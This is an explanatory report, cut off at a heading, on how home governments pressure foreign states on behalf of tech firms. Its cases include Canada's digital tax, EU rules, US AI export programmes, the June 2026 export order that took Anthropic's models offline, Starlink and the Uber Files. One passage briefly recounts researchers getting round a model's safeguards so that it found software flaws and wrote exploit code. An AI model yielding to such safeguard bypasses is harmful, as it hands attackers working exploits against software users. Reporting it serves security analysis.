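Canada announced a digital services tax in 2020 because many large technology companies might otherwise pay no tax on revenue from Canadians. The tax was 3 percent of that revenue, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On Friday 27 June, President Donald Trump ended all trade talks with Canada in retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Drops Tax That Infuriated Trump to Restart Talks* (2025), which names Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, among the firms affected. Canada dropped the tax on Sunday 29 June, hours before it was due to take effect, according to Reuters' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with U.S* (2025).

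The amounts at stake explain why. Parliament's budget officer had expected the tax to raise about C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada was selling the United States about C$600 billion of goods a year, so a tariff that cut those sales by just a quarter of one percent would have cost exporters C$1.5 billion in revenue. That figure overstates the harm, because exporters would have lost less in profit than in revenue, but a serious tariff could have cut sales by much more. Neither Meta nor Alphabet could have threatened such a tariff alone.

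Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) says openly that the minister withdrew the tax to support trade negotiations. It also says Canada had always preferred an international agreement on such taxes, which may be true but doesn't explain why the government changed its mind that weekend.

So the US threat very probably changed Canada's decision. Whether the technology companies were behind the threat is a separate question.

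### Putting requests, threats and decisions on one timeline

An investigator can approach that question with a timeline.

1. Choose one decision by the host state, and find the last date on which officials still planned to decide differently.
2. Enter each request the firm or its trade associations made to the home government. In the United States, quarterly lobbying reports and comments filed with trade agencies are public.
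3. Enter the home government's threats, investigations and offers.
4. Enter pressure from anyone else, including local companies and other governments.
5. Look for requests that precede threats, and check whether the firm asked for what the government then did.

For Canada, the public record gives roughly this.

| Date | Companies' requests | US government | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | A trade association whose members include Google and Meta urges action against the tax | Objects to the tax | Prepares the law |
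| June 2024 | | | Tax becomes law |
| August 2024 | | Biden administration starts a formal dispute under the North American trade agreement | Keeps the tax |
| January 2025 | Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says he will work with Trump against governments that go after American companies | | |
| February 2025 | | Trump tells officials to consider tariffs against digital taxes | Keeps the tax |
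| 27 June 2025 | | Trump ends trade talks | |
| 29 June 2025 | | | Withdraws the tax |

The requests came before the threat, so the companies may have prompted it. But US officials also had their own reasons. Trump's first administration had investigated a similar French tax in 2019, and the Biden administration had begun a dispute over Canada's. A government may need no encouragement to object to a foreign tax that falls mainly on its own companies.

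A request can also precede a government threat by coincidence. Suppose trade associations complain about a tax on twelve randomly chosen days in a year. The chance that at least one complaint falls in the 30 days before any given threat is about 64 percent (1 − (335/365)^12), even if nobody in government reads them. If a company makes only one request that year, the chance is about 8 percent (30/365). A rare request shortly before the threat is therefore much better evidence than a routine one. The evidence is stronger still if the request names an unusual penalty that the government then imposes.

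The European case is more suspicious than the Canadian one. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries with digital taxes and rules that he considered discriminatory. Press reports at the time said that Zuckerberg had discussed digital taxes with him at the White House only days earlier. The conversation was private, recent and on the same subject, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg asked for tariffs, or that Trump, who had been attacking such taxes for months, needed to hear it from him. A note of the meeting could show whether Zuckerberg asked, but perhaps not whether he influenced Trump's decision.

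A firm that asks its own government to raise a complaint is lobbying, but it is steering if it asks for a penalty too severe for the host to resist and that penalty changes the host's decision. By that test, the evidence against the companies in the Canadian case is incomplete, although the evidence against the US government is strong.

### European rules and the visa bans

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to deal with illegal content and to be open about their advertising. In a cable of 4 August 2025, the State Department told US diplomats in Europe to lobby against it. On 5 December the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the act. Eleven days later the US trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the software company SAP and the AI developer Mistral.

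On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the act, and four people who ran organisations working against online hate and disinformation.

After the fine, Musk made the unusual public suggestion that the American response should also reach the individuals responsible. Within three weeks, the State Department imposed visa bans on five people. The timing alone doesn't show that his request led to the bans, because the department had announced a policy of visa bans for foreign "censorship" in May, about six months before the fine. The five people also fit his request poorly, since Breton had left the Commission in 2024 and the other four had no power to fine anyone. One of those four was Imran Ahmed, whose Center for Countering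 Digital Hate had won the dismissal of a lawsuit by X in 2024. X therefore had a motive to want him punished, but that isn't evidence that X chose his name.

It is also hard to say what the pressure achieved. The Commission kept enforcing its rules after the August threats, fining Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and X in December. In November it proposed to delay parts of the EU's AI law, which American companies and officials had criticised. But more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked in July for a two-year pause, so American pressure may not be the only reason for the delay.

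### Laws that keep data at home

A data-localisation law requires companies to store or process certain data inside the country. Such a law can help a regulator inspect the data. It might have helped Kenyan officials, who had to travel to Germany to oversee Worldcoin's data deletions. It also raises costs for foreign cloud and AI firms, which would rather serve many countries from one data centre.

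In early 2026 journalists reported on a cable that told US diplomats to lobby against these laws. The cable also told them to track and counter proposals that would constrain American technology companies, and to promote an international certification scheme for data transfers, according to Pascal's newsletter post *The US state apparatus acting less like a neutral referee of markets*. ChatGPT wrote the post as a summary of a TechCrunch article, so it is a lead rather than proof, and an official should check the cable itself. The instructions to diplomats don't show who suggested them, so they don't establish the post's claim that Silicon Valley is "a co-author of statecraft".

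Indonesia's trade negotiations show how such lobbying can become harder to refuse. In July 2025 the United States lowered a threatened tariff on Indonesian goods from 32 percent to 19 percent, and in the same framework Indonesia agreed to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the United States. Indonesia had many other reasons to want the lower tariff, so Washington may have given up very little for the data clause. This makes it hard to judge how much any technology company contributed. The best evidence would be an early draft of the clause and the name of whoever proposed it.

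### The American SI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The programme that supports OpenAI's agreement with Chile, formerly the American AI Exports Program, is now officially called the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which Trump made the federal government's preferred term for AI on 29 September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still say AI, so anyone requesting documents should use both names.

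The programme rests on Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Its stated purpose is to get American "AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. The governance models matter most to a host state, because a government that buys American software may not want American ideas about how to regulate it. The order also makes the Secretary of State responsible for coordinating technical, financial and diplomatic resources to support the chosen exports.

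Companies form a consortium and propose a package that includes hardware, data, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). US commercial diplomats will offer these packages to foreign governments from a "menu". A chosen package gets priority in talks between governments, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans. A second phase, for single deals that don't cover every layer, opened for applications on 30 November.

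The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, has more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. Pascal's post, citing The Verge, also describes a "Tech Corps" of Peace Corps volunteers who will help countries in the programme adopt American AI.

The Commerce Department named the 33 consortia the day before OpenAI announced its agreement with Chile, but the timing may be a coincidence. The longer timeline is more informative. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to promote the worldwide adoption of American AI. It launched OpenAI for Countries in May, and the executive order followed in July. So OpenAI asked for something like the programme before it existed, and began seeking such agreements without it. This was ordinary lobbying, since the request was public and many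 other companies wanted the same thing.

OpenAI calls itself an "anchor partner" of the programme, but the known US backing for the Chilean agreement is promotional. Chile faces no known penalty for letting the agreement lapse. A Chilean official could watch for a change by adding to the timeline any US–Chile trade talks and any amendments to the AI bill that Chile's government sent to Congress in 2024. If American negotiators asked for changes to the bill that OpenAI had also requested, the backing would go beyond promotion.

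Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could end up approving deals that industry "would pursue anyway". Their concern is wasteful policy, but the possibility also matters to an investigator, because if OpenAI would have reached the same agreement without help, Washington's support does little to explain why Chile signed. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) reported that the government would put diplomatic resources into partnerships with countries that exporters wanted to target. In such cases companies choose the country before diplomats get involved, so it is worth asking for the lists of countries that companies submitted.

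In December 2025 the United States launched a related initiative, Pax Silica, to build AI supply chains among allied countries, from minerals to chips and models. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads it, described it as an economic security agreement among "aligned partners", in a statement that Yew and colleagues quote. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign. In August 2026 the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

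These are agreements between states, and joining one isn't evidence that a company has influenced anyone. But they can give a government more to lose if it later refuses a company. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement that allows Qatar to import tens of billions of dollars of advanced American chips. If Qatar later considered a law that an American AI firm disliked, it would have to consider the risk to future chip imports, even if nobody mentioned them.

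### Chinese firms under the same test

China has promoted its network companies for much longer. In 2009 the state-owned China Development Bank agreed to provide up to $30 billion in credit for customers of Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker. Like the American export loans, this credit made it cheaper for customers to buy.

Home governments have also used threats to support a firm. In December 2019 China's ambassador to Germany, Wu Ken, said that excluding Huawei from the country's 5G network would have consequences, and mentioned German car sales in China. That month a Danish newspaper described a recording in which Faroese officials discussed a warning from another Chinese ambassador, who they said had linked a trade agreement to a 5G contract for Huawei. That ambassador denied making a threat.

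The United States had also put pressure on Germany. In March 2019 its ambassador warned that it might share less intelligence with Germany if Germany used Huawei's equipment. Germany delayed a firm decision for years and in 2024 agreed with its network operators to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. Chinese pressure may have contributed to the delay, but German operators also wanted to avoid the expense of replacing equipment they already had. No public record shows that Huawei asked for Wu's threat.

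The absence of such a record is weaker evidence about Huawei than it would be about Meta. China has no equivalent of the American lobbying reports, so the second step of the timeline may stay empty whatever the company did. Chinese law also requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, which makes an instruction from the government to the company more plausible. An investigator should allow for this without treating it as proof that the government gave any particular instruction.

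There is less public evidence of Beijing making threats on behalf of Chinese AI firms. South Korea's data protection authority investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, for sending users' data abroad. When several governments restricted DeepSeek's app in early 2025, China's foreign ministry complained that they were politicising technology. A complaint without a penalty is ordinary diplomacy, whether it comes from Beijing or Washington. DeepSeek's models also give Beijing little leverage, because a ministry abroad that has its own copy can keep using it.

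### Ordinary diplomacy or coercion

Governments of every kind help their companies sell abroad. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) counts $383 billion in deals that companies won with official support between January 2025 and October 2026, compared with $73.4 billion in the same part of the Biden administration. The department has an incentive to claim credit for deals that would have happened anyway, but the figures show that both administrations provided this support. Supporters can also point out that a tax aimed mostly at foreign companies invites a response. In its dispute with Canada, the Biden administration used a procedure that Canada had accepted by treaty and threatened nothing beyond it.

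Some supporters want to go further for strategic reasons. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that exports would make American AI "the global default" and counter China's influence. A small state might welcome the rivalry, since two governments competing to supply it may offer better terms.

The case for calling the pressure coercive is strongest where the penalty has nothing to do with the dispute. Under the EU's 2023 anti-coercion law, a country is coercive if it interferes with the legitimate choices of the EU or a member state by using or threatening measures that affect trade or investment to change a particular decision. By that definition, Trump's treatment of Canada was coercive. He put the trade of farmers and carmakers at risk over a tax on technology companies, and Canada had a weekend to respond.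 The visa bans fit the definition less neatly because they restrict travel rather than trade. They are still worrying, because they punish individuals for taking part in a debate about European law.

Canada gave up the tax in return for talks that aimed at an agreement by 21 July. The two sides missed that date, and on 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent. The concession could be defended as the kind of trade countries make in every negotiation, but this outcome weakens that defence.

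## Finding out who can cut off the service

A government that promotes its AI firms abroad can also order them to stop serving foreigners. The United States gave such an order in June 2026, and within hours users everywhere lost access to two of Anthropic's models. An official who relies on a foreign AI service therefore needs to know who could withdraw it, whether that is the firm, its owner or a government with which the official has no contract.

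### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released the two models, which were versions of the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

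Officials and the firm disagreed about how dangerous this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the firm had refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the firm tested, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

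At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the firm needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and apologises to customers.

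On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. The partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's older models kept working, so a ministry using Claude Opus 4.8 would have noticed nothing. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which left little time to build anything important on it. Some businesses had already done so, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that those businesses' work stopped mid-task. Withdrawing a model that ministries had used for three years would be far more disruptive.

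The length of a cut-off matters too. If the benefits ministry in the earlier example had lost its only supplier for 18 days, it would have ended with about 31,000 unread claims (12,000 a week for just over two and a half weeks). If staff had read the oldest claims first, no family would have waited three weeks. But on the first day nobody could have told the ministry whether the cut-off would last 18 days or two years, so it would not have known whether to start a 30-week replacement.

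### How an export rule stopped a running model

American export law covers technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department usually controls an item by publishing a rule, but it can also privately notify one company that a particular export now needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In his letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

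The order applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a deemed export. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The rule therefore depends on the user's nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time. An IP address shows only roughly where a user is. Blocking foreign addresses would have left a French engineer in Boston with illegal access and needlessly cut off an American in Paris.

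Lawyers doubt that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives its parameters or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department concluded that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter also applied to Canadians and Danes.

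The government's best argument is that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology itself through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, but that the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export.

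These doubts should give a host state little comfort, because an order based on a weak legal argument can still keep a service offline for as long as the company is unwilling to risk prosecution. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, after its staff had been without Fable 5 for eleven days. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

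### Whether the order was aimed at Europe

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the practical effect "a global kill switch". Writing before the letter's text was public, he thought its legal basis plausible but criticised the lack of standards and said Congress should set up a proper process. At the G7 summit on 17 June, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched access off like a light, Newsday (2026) reported, and said France would put more money into its own AI industry.

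In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that many Europeans misread what happened and that the government wanted the models offline for everyone. It reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily, including for American users. When Anthropic refused, officials needed a legal tool that worked immediately, and no American law gave them a clear power to recall AI software at home. Export law was available, but it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. On this account, the nationality rule was a result of using export law, not the government's aim.

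Christakis is probably right about the motive, since a measure aimed at Europe would be unlikely to deprive millions of Americans of the model too. But his argument relies on press reports of private conversations, and the later exemption complicates it, because from 26 to 30 June some American organisations could use Mythos 5 while foreign ones could not. Chatham House notes that the European Union obtained an offer of access to the model after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days.

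Macron's warning is about the capacity to cut off a service, so it holds even if Christakis is right. The US government showed that it could make Anthropic withdraw a model, and Anthropic showed that it could withdraw one worldwide in an evening. A host state is exposed to both the government and the firm, since the firm could use the same controls for its own reasons. But neither is known to have asked a foreign government for anything in return for restoring access, so the episode is not an example of steering.

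Americans also lost access partly because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. If AI firms start checking nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and the government issuing it would face much less opposition at home. Officials should take note if a supplier begins asking users for proof of citizenship, even for innocent reasons such as preventing fraud.

### Starlink and the prosecutor's email

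In Ukraine, the company's owner made the decision. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that the Ukrainian army came to rely on after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukrainian naval drones guided through Starlink lost their connection on their way to attack the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Isaacson corrected this after Musk said that the area had never had coverage and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions prevented him from activating the service there without permission. If so, Washington was partly responsible.

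In 2025, press reports citing people familiar with the matter said that Musk had ordered coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a counteroffensive, and that troops lost communications. SpaceX disputed the reporting. Removing a service that soldiers are already using is more serious than refusing to extend it. If the reports are accurate, Musk came close to steering, because he interfered with a government's military decisions through a service it could not replace.

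The International Criminal Court (ICC), an international organisation, buys software much as a ministry does. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies generally may not provide services to a person under such sanctions. In May, news outlets reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection.

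Both versions could be true if the court's own staff closed the mailbox to protect everyone else's service. The mailbox's administrator log would probably show who closed it. Either way, the pressure came from American sanctions, and Washington did not need to send Microsoft a special order. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

| | Starlink, 2022 | ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
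|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the decision | Musk, who also cited US sanctions | Disputed between Microsoft and the court | US Commerce Department |
| Who lost the service | Ukrainian forces in certain areas | One official | All users |
| Pressure from the home state | Sanctions covering Crimea | Sanctions naming the prosecutor | A direct order |
| Known aim | To avoid escalating the war, according to Musk | To punish the court's investigations | To stop a security risk |

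The ICC case is the most worrying politically, because the US government used sanctions to change what a foreign institution did. It is also the easiest to overlook, because a test that switches off the whole service would not show what happens when only the minister loses access.

An official can find out much of this before signing a contract.

1. Find out which company operates the machines that run the service and can stop them. It may be a cloud provider rather than the model's developer.

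2. List the governments that can give that company orders, including through its parent company.

3. Ask whether one person controls the firm, and whether the contract limits what that person can do.

4. Ask whether the firm can cut off users by country, by nationality or by name.

### Access for chosen customers

A firm or a government can also gain leverage by deciding who gets a model in the first place. On 26 June 2026, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to "a small group of trusted partners". It did this at the US government's request and told the government who was taking part. In November, OpenAI gave NATO access to its cyber models.

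Selective access gives a government something to bargain with, even though sharing a powerful hacking tool cautiously is sensible and a host state has no right to every new product. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that states may have to accept conditions, such as limits on technology cooperation with China, and say that the United Arab Emirates has already accepted such terms. At the G7, leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", and Macron explored options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). A host state judging such a scheme would need to know whether the firm or its home government chooses the partners, and what the partners must promise.

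A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, but it also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company may therefore be able to bring chips into Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can. This could push Singapore's ministries towards the American company, even though the rule does not require them to use it.

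The same rule abolished the export-control category for model parameters, which the previous administration had created but which never took effect. Without a published rule for models, another cut-off would probably begin with another private letter.

### The chokepoint effect

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states can exploit global networks that depend on a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international transfers, disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions. Iran could still produce oil but had much more trouble collecting payment for it.

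Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits this pattern, with the hub being a handful of products and the cloud systems that run them. The comparison is good, but AI customers should find it easier to leave than Iran's banks did. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a ministry can read benefit claims with a model that no other ministry uses. The threat of a cut-off should therefore weaken as more customers prepare to leave.

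The panopticon effect has received less attention. When Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic committed to telling the US government about malicious activity. It already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse. Both measures have a clear security purpose, and neither shows that Washington reads foreign ministries' requests. A ministry should still ask what the firm would count as malicious and whether it would tell the ministry about any report to the US government.

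Firms obey their home states when an order carries criminal penalties. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order but complied the same evening. The government had other leverage over it as well. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could turn off its models at will. AI firms earn a growing share of their revenue from foreign customers, which makes them reluctant to leave foreign markets, but this did not prevent the June withdrawal.

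Firms have more influence over their home government's rules than over a particular order it gives them. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to submit models for voluntary testing 30 days before release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. An owner can also act alone where the home state has given no instruction, as Musk did in Ukraine. So a host state cannot safely assume that the home government will restrain the firm, or that the firm will resist the home government.

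### Remedies and what they cost

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection besides a second supplier and an open-weight fallback. These layers differ in cost and in whose decision to cut off the service they protect against.

| Remedy | Approximate cost | If the firm withdraws | If the home state orders a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and transition terms in contracts | Mostly legal work | Gives the customer time | Helps little if the order takes effect at once |
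| A second supplier from another home state | Varies with the service | Takes over the work | Takes over, unless both states impose controls |
| Open-weight models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Keep working | Keep working until the hardware needs replacing |
| A model adapted to national needs | Under $10 million each | Keeps working if run locally | The same |
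| Testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Make a switch possible | The same |
| Control of data and powers to audit | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Protect records but not the service | The same |
| An agreement between governments | Little money, but possibly political concessions | Does little | Helps if the home state keeps its word |

Contracts are the cheapest remedy and the easiest to neglect. Spencer Fane, an American law firm, points out that an 18-day suspension was too long for the common clauses that give small refunds for brief outages, and too short for those that let a customer end the contract. A better clause would require the supplier to help move the customer to another model, whoever caused the interruption.

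Agreements between governments could include published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand and exemptions for allies. Lutnick's letter of 30 June includes none of these and reserves the right to reimpose the controls. Even a friendly state may want more than a promise, as satellite navigation shows. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Few states could build frontier AI alone. After the June cut-off, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU work with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore (Fortune, 2026).

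An open-weight fallback gives the most protection, but how well it performs depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so customers using those models would see a smaller difference. Even so, a cyber-defence agency that switched to Kimi K3 would probably lose much more capability than an office that uses AI only to read forms.

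The strongest objection to spending this money is that the June 2026 episode may have been an aberration that commercial pressure corrected within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked. One episode is too little evidence to show how often they do, so it makes sense to start with measures that are useful anyway, such as better contracts and trained staff, and to buy domestic machines only for services that cannot safely stop.

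Open-weight models could also become harder to obtain. In July 2026, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies publicly defended open models in response to reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. China could also stop its firms from publishing new models. A ministry that wants an open-weight model as a fallback should download and test it while it is still available.

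## Tracing hidden lobbying, with the Uber Files as the model case

A company can lobby a minister for years without outsiders finding out. The Uber Files are the best-documented recent example. They consist of more than 124,000 emails, text messages and other internal documents from the American ride-hailing company Uber, covering 2013 to 2017. Mark MacGann, who had run Uber's lobbying in Europe, gave them to the Guardian, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Davies, Goodley and colleagues (2022) broke the story that July in *Uber broke laws, duped police and secretly lobbied governments, leak reveals*.

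The fullest account of Uber's conduct in one country comes from a French parliamentary inquiry, which heard 120 people in six months. Danielle Simonnet, the left-wing MP who wrote the inquiry's main report, argues in *Commission d'enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023) that Emmanuel Macron secretly helped the company while he was economy minister, from 2014 to 2016. The inquiry's chairman, Benjamin Haddad, who belongs to Macron's party, argues in a long reply in the same volume that ministers behaved properly.

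### Uber's method in France

Uber came to Paris in 2012 with professional drivers, under a 2009 law that had opened the market for pre-booked cars. In February 2014 it added UberPop, which let people with no professional licence carry passengers in their own cars. An October 2014 law left little doubt that this was illegal, but Uber kept running the service until July 2015.

Meanwhile, Uber built up a large user base. MacGann testified that it used billions of dollars from investors to offer rides at prices that made no economic sense. UberPop had 500,000 users, according to a study that Uber paid for. When a colleague suggested suspending the service in June 2015, MacGann replied that they would lose their only bargaining tool.

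Investors helped Uber reach ministers. Google had put at least $250 million into the company, and in September 2014 Google's head of public affairs in France asked an adviser to Macron whether the minister could see Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Macron and Kalanick met two days later. Uber also sought money from the French billionaires Bernard Arnault and Xavier Niel, partly for their political contacts. Both invested, but MacGann said they were of little political use.

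The company hired people with inside knowledge of the government, including a former communications adviser to the transport minister. It also paid the lobbying firm Fipra nearly €2.5 million for eight months' work in several countries.

To support its arguments, Uber paid two economists, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar, €100,000 for a study of its drivers. The study, published in March 2016, reported that drivers took in an average of €19.90 an hour before car and fuel costs, about twice the minimum wage. In a February 2015 email, Landier had already listed "promising" themes, such as that Uber creates good jobs. Landier and Thesmar reply that they named Uber as the client on the study's first page and never called the study independent. A consultancy, iStrat, also placed 19 favourable articles on 13 news sites, some under pseudonyms, at a cost of €55,250.

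Uber's staff used what they called a "kill switch" to block investigators by cutting an office's computers off from the company's files. Uber used it at least twelve times, in several countries, between November 2014 and December 2015. When French consumer-protection officials visited in November 2014, staff cut the connection within fifteen minutes. In October 2015 they cut off two employees' access because social security inspectors had entered the building, but the inspectors had come to see a different company.

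### Macron and the 250 hours of training

The most important question about Macron is whether Uber got him to relax the 250-hour training requirement for professional drivers so that it could recruit faster. After Kalanick met Macron on 20 January 2015, Uber's French manager described a two-part plan that he said they had agreed on. A friendly MP would propose amendments, and a publicity campaign would then build support for a government order relaxing the requirement.

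Socialist MP Luc Belot tabled four amendments that Uber had drafted. Macron opposed them in the debate and none passed, but he said he agreed with one of the proposals and that a ministerial order would deal with it. On 3 July, the day Uber closed UberPop, Macron texted Kalanick that the interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, had "accepted the deal". In February 2016 three ministers signed an order that cut driver training to seven hours and relied on an exam instead. A few weeks earlier, Uber had heard that the order might limit the number of exam sessions. It lobbied Macron's staff, and the limit was gone the next day.

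The prime minister, the transport minister and Cazeneuve all told the inquiry they had made no such deal. The transport minister said the old training market was suspect and the number of licences did not surge after the change. Haddad counts at most four direct exchanges between Macron and Kalanick after their first meeting, and says none of Uber's requests to Macron succeeded. MacGann dislikes the word "deal", but described a political agreement in which Uber got much more than it would have without Macron.

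Uber's messages are good evidence of what it asked for but weaker evidence of why officials acted, because lobbyists like to tell their bosses they have succeeded. Macron's text is more useful because it came from the minister, but it complicates Simonnet's account, because if Cazeneuve had accepted a deal, Macron was not keeping it from the rest of the government. Macron's former advisers might have been the best witnesses, but the inquiry's governing committee refused to call them.

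Uber's lobbying was hidden, since the public could not find out what it had asked for. The lobbying probably also affected the training rule, although the government had other reasons to change it. The evidence of steering is therefore fairly strong, and much stronger than the evidence that Macron got anything in return. MacGann gave Macron's 2017 presidential campaign €7,500 in each of two years, the legal limit, and said the money was his own. Macron has defended his contacts with Uber and said he would do the same again.

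A second episode shows how easily an investigator can read too much into a message. In October 2015 the police prefect in Marseille banned an Uber service from parts of the city. MacGann complained to Macron by text, and Macron promised to look into it personally. Two weeks later the prefect replaced the order, and Uber thanked Macron. But the prefect testified that the new order was broader, and a journalist at Le Monde who had worked on the files thought the first order would not have survived a legal challenge. Uber's messages also show that its staff were negotiating with Cazeneuve's office, so Macron may have had little to do with the change.

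### Neelie Kroes and the waiting period

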